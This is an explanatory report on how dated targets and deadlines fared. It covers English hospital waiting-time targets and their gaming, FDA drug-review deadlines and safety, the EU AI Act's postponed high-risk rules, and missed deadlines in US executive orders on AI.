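During the 1990s the British government promised patients in England and Scotland that they would wait no more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. No manager's job depended on keeping the promise. In 2000 the government began lowering the maximum for England. It fell to 15 months in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004 and 6 in 2005, and finally to 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don’t Always Get What You Want* from the Office of Health Economics, a British research body.

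The government also gave each hospital a public rating of zero to three stars, based partly on its waiting times. Managers of the worst performers risked dismissal, while those of the best gained more freedom to run their hospitals. Critics called the system "targets and terror".

Scotland took control of its own health service in 1999 and did not copy the system. It kept a 12-month guarantee, published no waiting times for individual hospitals and attached no penalties for managers. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used this split as a natural experiment. They calculated the change in England minus the change in Scotland:

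effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

If both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, this removes whatever affected them equally, such as new surgical methods. The researchers checked the years before the split and found no significant difference in trend.

Between 1997–1999 and 2000–2004, the share of people on the waiting list who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data. The lower estimate is a reduction of about 20% from the original share. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 35% for waits over nine months and 60% for waits over a year. The effect appeared almost at once and grew over the following years. Setting targets in yearly steps probably helped, since a manager with a target due next March cannot leave the work to a successor, as a government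 with a ten-year target can.

Part of the gap opened because waits in Scotland grew longer in 2001 and 2002. England may also have increased health spending faster. When Propper and colleagues allowed for spending, and separately for staff numbers, the estimated effect became smaller in most cases but did not disappear. They could not separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the penalties and the new attention to individual hospitals, because all three arrived together.

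Ambulances allow a rougher test of the penalties alone. From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still managed only 40%. The government then made it a key target for the star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 the worst service reported nearly 70%. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives these figures but also shows that they are unreliable, because inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If the times had been recorded honestly, the number of calls would tail off gradually on both sides of the eight-minute mark. In the altered records, it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped just after.

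Bevan and Hood define gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point" or letting performance slip where no target applies, and they found many examples of both. To meet a four-hour limit in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them in time, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. Others cancelled operations during the weeks when officials were measuring performance. One hospital put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this.

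In the most serious case, which involved eye patients, a large hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Follow-up research on the waiting-time targets, summarized in OHE (2016), found no sign that care got worse overall, as measured by deaths and readmissions. Neither measure counts patients who go blind while waiting for a check-up, so both findings can be true.

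It is unclear how much of the reported improvement was false, because no one systematically audited the figures behind the ratings. Bevan and Hood called this gap the "audit hole" and suspected that ministers, who also benefited from good numbers, preferred not to check. Auditors who did check 41 hospital trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) in 2002 found reporting errors in 19 of them and deliberate misreporting in three.

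However, the evidence that hospital waits fell also includes figures that managers had less reason to improve. Propper and colleagues used hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge waiting times. England improved relative to Scotland by about as much in these records as in one version of the official lists. But the downward trend within England was less clear in the discharge records, so the official lists may somewhat overstate the improvement.

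Scotland's figures were distorted too, even without the threat of dismissal. The published figures left out patients who had postponed treatment, those whom doctors considered a low priority and some others. In December 2002 this removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. By March 2004 the published share waiting over nine months was close to zero, but it was more than 10% with the missing patients included. A government may choose convenient definitions just to look good. England's penalties gave managers more reason to manipulate the figures, but also a reason to treat people sooner.

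### US drug reviews: deadlines met at some cost in safety

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained about the delays. Under a law passed that year, companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which offered a significant advance over existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Congress later cut the 12 months to ten. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose fees worth tens of millions of dollars.

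Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average is longer than the deadline because many applications go through more than one round of review. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines explain only part of the drop.

In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Dan Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times, CTV News reported. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Before the deadlines existed, approvals of standard drugs did not bunch around the tenth or twelfth month of review. A peak then appeared in the twelfth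 month and moved to the tenth when the deadline did. Few explanations other than the deadlines would fit that shift. Bunching isn't harmful in itself, since many people finish work just before it is due, as AI companies later did with their safety frameworks.

There is more dispute about whether the late approvals were less safe. The 2008 study looked for drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons or that received a new boxed warning, the most serious kind of warning on an American drug label. The FDA replied with its own count of the same drugs, 88 approved near the deadline and 226 others. Carpenter then admitted his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the agency had missed many too, and published revised figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures.

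| Count | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or boxed warning, Carpenter's first count | 14% | 3% |
| Withdrawal or boxed warning, Carpenter's revised count | 15% | 5% |
| Withdrawal, FDA count | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| New boxed warning, FDA count | 11.4% | 8.4% |

The FDA correctly stressed that neither of its differences was statistically significant, but its withdrawal rates rest on just five drugs in one group and six in the other. With so few cases, even a real doubling of the risk would be hard to tell from chance. Both sides found more problems among the drugs approved near the deadline, so they disagree mainly about the size of the difference.

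The 2012 study used a slightly longer period and controlled for each drug's novelty, the disease it treated and the company's experience. A drug approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal. Both results were statistically significant, but the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of about 1.5 to more than 30, so 6.9 is only a rough estimate.

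Another group of researchers found a smaller effect. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found 1.9 times as many later safety problems among those approved near a deadline. Drugs with reviews of under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest. This suggests that speed itself was not dangerous. Reviewers can approve an easy case quickly and safely, but they may still have open questions about a doubtful one when the deadline arrives.

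That leads to a rival explanation, that drugs approved late in the process were riskier to begin with, which probably accounts for some of the difference. But drugs approved after the deadline had also taken long to review, yet they were in the safer comparison group. Carpenter and colleagues also cite a 2003 government survey in which FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. They found that the agency consulted its outside advisers on fewer drugs once it had deadlines. They had weaker evidence that it consulted them least on drugs approved just before a deadline.

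Regulators can also rush when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that the drugs approved then have more harmful effects. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA told reporters that almost 40% of its approvals came in December from the 1980s up to 1992, and that they had since spread more evenly through the year. Giving each application its own deadline may therefore have replaced one big December rush with many smaller ones.

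The law set a deadline for the FDA to decide on a drug, but the agency could still refuse approval. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, pointed to this in 2008 when she said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. The option to refuse protects patients in principle, but a refusal means more work and an angry company, so a reviewer with a few small doubts may prefer to approve. Faster approval also saves lives when a drug is good, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

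### What went with action and with distortion

People acted most reliably when they controlled the outcome. The Council could pass laws, finance ministers could cut spending, and hospital managers could reschedule operations. Control also explains some differences between targets in the same system. The King's Fund, a British health charity, found that the government had met or made considerable progress on many of its health targets, but not on reducing health inequalities, which depend on income, housing and much else outside hospitals.

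A countable task also helped, because others could see who was late. But a count's usefulness depended on how it was defined. A single market law had a public text, so no minister could pretend that the Council had passed it when it hadn't. By contrast, the ambulance service recorded its own response times, and a deficit depended on rules about what counts as income.

Penalties for missing a date gave people a reason both to act and to cheat. English hospitals and countries trying to join the euro made real improvements but also reported false figures. The distortion was worst where those who made the promise supplied their own figures and narrowly missing the target had much worse consequences than narrowly meeting it. A country with a deficit of 3.0% could join the euro and one with 3.1% might not, so governments had a strong reason to use accounting tricks to remove the last tenth of a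 point. A penalty that grows with the size of the shortfall would give less reason to manipulate a result close to the target.

When people couldn't fake the date or the number, they saved time on whatever the target left out. An FDA approval date is public, but nobody can measure how carefully a reviewer read the last set of trial results. Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, some uncertainty about what inspectors will check and when, and more visits in person. All of these cost money, and a surprise inspection works only if the inspector can recognize good work.

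In a dated AI commitment, the choice of task matters as much as the penalty. A developer can easily publish a safety framework by a set date, and anyone can check that it did. But if the law fines only lateness, the frameworks will probably be punctual and uneven in quality. A regulator with 90 days to review a new model would face the FDA's problem. It would need to be able to reject the model, or ask for more time on a hard case, without losing its budget.

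### How far five cases can support a general claim

These five programmes differ in many ways besides their penalties. The single market had political support from business, countries such as Italy stood to gain lower interest rates from the euro, and English hospitals received much more money while the targets were in force. Because there are more differences than cases, comparing the programmes cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. They are also famous cases rather than a random sample, and researchers are less likely to study dated programmes that failed quietly.

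Comparisons within a programme are more convincing because more stays the same. English ambulance services had the same eight-minute target before and after it affected their ratings. Euro members faced the same 3% limit before and after they joined. England and Scotland had shared a health service until 1999. In each case, a credible penalty went with more effort on whatever officials measured. It is reasonable to expect the same elsewhere, although none of these cases shows how large the penalty has to be.

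The Millennium Development Goals suggest that a date can be useful without a penalty. Progress on child deaths and HIV sped up even though no one faced punishment, probably because donors paid for much of the work and doctors already had vaccines and drugs that worked. People in the other programmes also mostly knew how to do what they had promised, such as passing a law or replacing a hip. AI developers don't yet have reliable safeguards for every ability they may create. A penalty can make them look harder for the missing safeguards, but it can't ensure that they find them by the date.

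## How the EU AI Act's dates were set, missed and moved

The EU's AI Act gave companies legal deadlines for requirements that nobody had yet turned into technical instructions. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and lawmakers spread its duties over the following three years so that companies and regulators could prepare. The earliest duties began on schedule. Most of the rules for "high-risk" AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a new law postponed them six days before that date.

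The Act treats two groups of AI as high-risk. The first is sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as surgical robots. The Act also bans some practices and makes companies tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, with more for models above the Act's compute threshold.

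The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved only some of the AI Act's dates.

| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
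| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A testing scheme ("regulatory sandbox") in every country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

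### Why the high-risk rules depended on standards

The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, but gives little detail on how to meet them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must look for biases in its data and correct them. To do so, it has to decide how many applicants to test, which groups to compare and how large a difference in scores is acceptable. An inspector may later disagree with any of those choices.

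The EU relies on harmonised standards to settle such questions. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. The single market programme had used the same division of labour. Under the AI Act, companies had to comply by a fixed date, but there was no reliable date for the standards they would follow.

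Companies can legally comply without the standards, as the European Commission reminded national officials in December 2025 in its slides for the *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). But a company that does so must invent its own method and be ready to defend it, which is easier for a large bank than for a firm of twenty people. The missing standards affected biometric systems, such as face recognition, more directly, because a developer may check its own system only if it applies harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must hire an outside assessor that a national authority has approved, and governments were late in setting up that approval system too.

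### Who missed which deadline

In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on the Act's text, and when it was published in July 2024 the bodies had nine months left. The bodies missed the deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies published the first harmonised standard that month and were still developing the rest.

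That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It appeared two months after the original start date of August 2026. If lawmakers had kept that date, companies would have had to comply before any standard was finished.

National governments also fell behind. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the Act, and the Commission later cited delays in naming them as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council accepted this reason but did not say in their explanation how many countries were late, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem was. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

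Developers of general-purpose models had a different aid, a voluntary code of practice showing how they could meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission's AI Office. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, ten weeks late. Lawmakers still kept the start date for the duties, which was about three weeks away.

Those responsible for these delays faced few consequences. Companies could be fined under the Act, but unlike England's hospital managers, they did not control the work that was late. Standards bodies had to finish the standards, and governments had to appoint the regulators.

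### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed replacing the fixed start date for the high-risk rules with a readiness condition. The Commission would first have to confirm by a formal decision that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules for high-risk uses would start six months after that decision, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after it. Each group also had a long-stop date, on which its rules would apply even without that decision.

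For high-risk uses, the rule amounts to:

start = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

For AI in regulated products, the interval would have been 12 months and the long-stop date 2 August 2028.

| Commission confirms readiness | High-risk uses | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
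| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A decision after 2 June 2027 would therefore have made no difference to high-risk uses, as the Commission told national officials. When they asked why it did not just pick later dates, it answered that the original timetable had not allowed enough time for preparation. It said that linking the start of the rules to the tools would give companies legal certainty, while the long-stop dates would keep the rules predictable.

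The condition was looser than a promise to wait for standards, because the Commission could also have relied on its own guidelines or on "common specifications", which it can adopt itself when standards are missing. The proposal did not define "adequate". In the December slides, the Commission said it had requested standards on every subject where it thought companies needed support, and would write temporary guidelines to cover the most delayed ones. It would therefore have judged whether documents it had partly written were adequate. The rules might have started earlier as a result, since the Commission could have filled a gap without waiting for the standards bodies. But nobody outside the Commission could have predicted the decision by counting finished standards.

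The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of the amendments. It called them technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept for the timetable, because later fixed dates were an obvious alternative. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when the Commission has a choice between policy options.

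### Why Parliament and the Council wanted fixed dates

Companies were already preparing for August 2026 when the proposal came out, and some commentators complained that it left those companies without a date. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* argued that the Commission would keep the power to move the deadlines again. This was only partly right, because the Commission could have started the rules early but would have needed a new law to delay them past the long-stop dates.

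Industry was divided, and Niestadt's briefing describes the main positions. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to wait for harmonised standards and official guidance, because its members needed both to comply. Two telecoms associations wanted the rules to wait until a full year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also supported linking the timing to standards. But CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

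The Council adopted those two dates as its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees followed five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council were both concerned that the Commission's draft would leave companies unsure when the rules would take effect.

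Lawmakers chose the Commission's long-stop dates, which gave companies the longest delay the Commission had offered. If the supporting tools were late, the rules would start on the same day under either design, with or without standards. The Commission's version would have protected people sooner only if the tools were ready early. The fixed dates did provide legal certainty, but a fixed date in the summer of 2027 would have provided just as much.

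How much earlier the rules might have started is guesswork. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on the day the new law took effect, relying on guidelines alone, the rules for high-risk uses would have begun in late January 2027, ten months before the fixed date. With only one standard published by October 2026, a decision in spring 2027 seems a more realistic best case, and it would have brought the start forward by a few months at most. Companies would have had at least six months' notice. The readiness condition therefore offered a fairly small gain in protection and created a limited period of uncertainty, and it is understandable that lawmakers preferred a fixed date.

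Lawmakers set other dates by ordinary bargaining. The Commission and the Council wanted to give systems already on sale six more months to start marking AI-generated content. The parliamentary committees wanted three, and CCIA Europe wanted twelve. Lawmakers settled on four. They wrote in the final text that this would let companies adapt "within a reasonable time", a reason that could also justify three, six or twelve months.

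### A postponement that nearly came too late

August 2026 remained the legal deadline until the new law took effect. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about AI in regulated products and missed that date. They reached agreement in early May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

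The Official Journal, the authoritative source, shows that Parliament voted on the regulation on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and the act is dated 8 July. The regulation was published in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the adoption date as 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June.

For eight months, companies had to plan for a legally binding date that the Commission no longer wanted to keep, so the attempt to create legal certainty caused considerable uncertainty. If the negotiations had continued into August, the high-risk rules would have taken effect with no standards and without some of the national authorities in place.

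### What began on time

The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine bans, eight of which have applied since February 2025. Those eight took effect two days before the Commission published its guidelines on them. A company can comply with a ban by avoiding the banned practice, so it needs a technical standard less than a company that must show its product is accurate or fair.

The duties for general-purpose models require developers to do technical work, yet they began on time without harmonised standards. This casts some doubt on the claim that the high-risk rules could not have started without standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to the code of practice instead, although following the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

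The comparison is limited because only a few companies develop large general-purpose models, and they could help write the code and talk to the AI Office directly. High-risk systems come from many more companies, including small ones, in fields as different as recruitment and surgery. Model developers also had a year after their duties began before the Commission could fine them. A similar grace period for high-risk systems might have kept the August 2026 date and spared companies penalties while the standards were missing, but the Commission chose to move the whole set of rules.

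Lawmakers allowed less time for the ninth ban, which they added in the same amendment. It took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment itself. The ban covers AI systems made to produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Developers have to judge what is reasonable and adequate without a harmonised standard, much as the maker of recruitment software would have had to do in August 2026. Lawmakers evidently do not always regard a missing standard as a reason for delay, though the different treatment may be justified because the ban is much narrower than the high-risk rules and the harm is more obvious.

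A legal duty that starts on schedule shows only that lawmakers did not change its date. Companies may not have complied, and in some cases the duty applied to nobody. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to an important decision about them. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission acknowledged in its slides that postponing the main rules would leave it without practical effect, because no system would legally count as high-risk until those rules began. A person refused a loan by a bank that used a scoring system may have rights under data protection law, but will have to wait until December 2027 for the right to an explanation under Article 86.

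One duty that started on time was also changed later. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient" understanding of AI. The Commission argued that this wording was vague yet exposed companies to fines, and proposed replacing the duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage training. Lawmakers kept the duty on companies but weakened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but no longer have to ensure a particular level.

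### Companies that prepared early

Many companies and their advisers took the original date seriously. In December 2025, a month after the Commission proposed the delay, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), from the law firm William Fry, recommended that clients continue preparing for the high-risk rules because nobody knew whether the proposal would pass. However, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were relieved to have more time.

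The advice to keep preparing made sense even for a company that expected a delay. Suppose that preparing for a date that then moves wastes €100,000, and that being unprepared for a date that holds costs €500,000 (both figures are invented). If p is the probability that the date holds, then:

expected loss from preparing = (1 − p) × €100,000

expected loss from waiting = p × €500,000

Preparing is the better choice whenever p is above one-sixth. But if being unprepared costs only €50,000, p has to be above two-thirds. How strongly a date motivates companies to prepare therefore depends on the cost of missing it and on how firmly they believe in it. The 2026 postponement probably weakened that belief, and a company deciding how much to spend before December 2027 now has a precedent for waiting.

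There is no good measure of how much companies had spent by the time the dates moved. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but this figure excludes money they had already spent. The Commission also conceded that some compliance costs could be higher than it estimated when it proposed the Act, so the saving may be larger too.

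Some early preparation is still useful. A company that has listed its AI systems, documented its data and assigned someone to oversee each system will still need all of this in 2027. It may have to redo other work, such as its own tests for bias, if the eventual standards use different methods. In the meantime, it competes with rivals that have spent nothing on preparation.

Some of those rivals may never have to catch up. Under the Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption covers the type of system and not only the copies already sold. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years, while a competitor that launches a day later must meet every requirement. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by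 August 2030 in any case.)

By moving the start date, lawmakers extended this exemption to every private-sector system launched in the intervening 16 months. The delay will affect people long after it ends, although perhaps less than it seems, since software companies update their products often and some updates will count as significant changes. It also gives companies a reason to launch products just before the deadline, even if the products aren't ready. The companies that prepared early for August 2026 have the best grounds for complaint, because they paid to meet requirements from which slower competitors may now be exempt.

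### Did Brussels only buy time?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act's real fault is that it demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponement does not fix this.

Consumer groups and digital rights campaigners objected to the delay because they thought the requirements were worth having and that people would go without protection in the meantime. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025) that the proposals could let a biased model deny someone a loan without the person's knowledge. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply to such a case, but they do not require the developer to test and document the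 system before selling it.

Parliament and the Council defended the delay in the amendment, writing that late standards and delays in setting up authorities would have raised companies' costs so much that keeping the original date was not justified. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also considered the extension reasonable. On this view, starting the rules before anyone could apply them consistently would have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety, and different countries would have interpreted them differently.

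This is a better reply to the campaigners than to Raposo. If the requirements themselves are excessive, finishing the standards will only make that clearer. The amendment did make some changes beyond timing, such as moving machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law and simplifying some duties for medium-sized companies. But the core requirements for systems such as recruitment software stayed much the same, so "bought time" is a fair description for them.

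A delay can be worthwhile if people use the extra time. Lawmakers gave the Commission deadlines for some of its work. By 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law, and by 2 September 2027 guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale. The second date leaves companies with high-risk uses only three months to read the guidance and act on it. Lawmakers set no date for standards and other support, but asked the Commission in the amendment's preamble to have them ready "in due time". The Commission has also told governments that it will publish temporary guidelines well before December 2027 to cover any standards that are still missing.

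On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters because companies help write the standards that will bind them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is deliberate or caused by a hard technical problem. The readiness condition cannot have caused the first two missed deadlines, since both had passed before the Commission proposed it. Under the fixed dates, slow drafting no longer postpones the rules automatically, but it could still do so indirectly, because companies and standards bodies have seen lawmakers move a binding date when the standards were late.

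## Dates in AI pledges, executive orders and national plans

Lawmakers had to pass a new law to move the AI Act's dates, but other dated promises about AI are easier to drop. A president may tell agencies to act within 90 days, a government may set an adoption target for 2030, and companies may sign a pledge at a summit. Missing these dates usually doesn't lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Campaigners have also set a deadline for governments that never agreed to it.

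### How often US agencies meet their deadlines

American agencies have worked to deadlines for decades, so their record gives a rough idea of what to expect from an executive order on AI. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats deadlines as a basic way to control agencies that scholars had largely overlooked.

Later counts suggest that deadlines are a weak control on agencies. The R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* found that agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. It also cites a count showing that agencies missed 47% of the deadlines in President Obama's health care law, and another by the advocacy group Public Citizen showing that they missed 78% of the deadlines for 159 regulations due in 2011. A single-year count can exaggerate the problem,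 because a rule that is ten years late may appear in ten yearly lists while a punctual one soon drops off, but even 47% is a high failure rate for dates written into law.

Government deadlines can slip by more than a decade. A 2005 law set security standards for driving licences, with a first compliance deadline in 2008, but agencies put off rejecting licences that fell short until May 2025 (Sylvester 2024, *Compelling Compliance*). Agencies sometimes never issue a required rule, according to *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019).

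The R Street Institute study mainly blamed Congress for setting unrealistic dates and imposing no consequences on agencies that missed them. Congress can attach a penalty to a deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains, and did so when it tied the FDA's fees to the speed of drug reviews. Even without a penalty, people who would benefit from an overdue rule can sue. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes an environmental group that sued the Environmental Protection Agency over a rule six years late. The judge called the delay "egregious" and set new deadlines.

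Presidents also set deadlines, as Mastrodimos (2023) notes, but their orders normally state that they give nobody a right to sue. An agency head who misses such a deadline answers only to the president, who may object or may no longer be interested.

### Two presidential orders on AI

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave agencies more than a hundred tasks for its first year, most of them due within 30 to 365 days. A year later, the White House announced that agencies had finished every one on time. This was a self-assessment, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checked 13 tasks on management and hiring and found that agencies had completed all of them.

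Agencies seem to have done much worse on earlier AI orders. Stanford researchers examined two orders from President Trump's first term and a related 2020 law, and could verify that agencies had met fewer than 40% of the requirements. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers required public proof and the White House did not. Still, the 2023 order had advantages that could explain a better record. White House staff tracked the tasks and published progress after 90, 180 and 270 days. Many of the tasks also involved writing a report, issuing guidance or appointing an official, which an agency can do alone.

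Some of the work that agencies did on time under President Biden's executive order on AI did not last. Agencies had begun collecting reports from developers of very large models, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring these reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Trump's own order of 11 December 2025 was meant to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration considered burdensome. It set far fewer tasks, and agencies missed most of the deadlines.

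| Task | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: a published list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still missing in June |
| Commerce Department: a notice denying some broadband money to states with such laws | 11 March 2026 | Still missing in June; states were still waiting for guidance on the money at the end of September |
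| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | A proposed version on 1 July |
| White House: a recommendation for a federal law | No date | Published on 20 March |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws | No start date without the list |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the three items due in March were incomplete or unannounced. In June, Jung (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, confirmed that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main attempts to override state laws. It included the order, the White House recommendation and the FTC's statement,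 which it still described as proposed. It did not mention a list from Commerce.

Without Commerce's list of laws, the deadline for the Federal Communications Commission could not start. The order made one agency's deadline depend on another agency's work, much as the AI Act's high-risk rules depended on the standards bodies. Commerce was also supposed to pass the list to the Justice Department's task force, but the task force could sue without it, and the Justice Department did sue over Colorado's AI law.

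An agency's delay can cost others more than it costs the agency, as happened with federal broadband money. About $21 billion remained in a $42 billion programme, and states wanted to know how they could spend it. In June the head of NTIA, the agency in charge, told Congress that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September NTIA announced a new round of grants for homes without service but left other uses to later guidance, Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported. A day later it said that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting on 30 September, when *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on senators' efforts to get an answer. The delay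 cost the states money, though the AI order was only one of its many causes.

The FTC's proposed statement came almost four months late and did little of what the order had asked for. The order told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The statement says only that a state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", which is true of any state law. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) concludes that the statement makes no serious argument for overriding state laws and may even give the FTC more room to sue AI companies. Moriarty advised the FTC's previous, Democratic chair, but the sentence he criticises is as empty as he suggests. The FTC's announcement (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its example of a harmful state law, although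 Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker law in May.

Colorado's retreat is also the most likely example of the order having a real effect. The state rewrote its law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, before any court had ruled. But Colorado had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before Trump signed the order, and local businesses had opposed the law from the start. Elsewhere, the order seems to have deterred few legislators. Six months after Trump signed it, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

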